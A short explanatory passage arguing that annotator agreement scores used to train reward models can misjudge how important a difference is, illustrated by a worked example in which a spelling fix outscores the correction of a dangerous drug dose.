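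Agreement among repeated labels, like choice frequency, may not measure how important a difference is. Suppose four annotators all slightly prefer a response without a spelling mistake, giving that pair an agreement score of 0.5. On another pair, two annotators notice a dangerous drug dose and clearly prefer the response with the right one, while the other two miss it and slightly prefer the dangerous response for its style. The second pair's score is (1 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5) / 4, or 0.25, so the reward model learns that correcting the spelling is the larger improvement. If other annotators miss the error equally often, asking a hundred of them would make the estimate of 0.25 more precise but wouldn't raise it.
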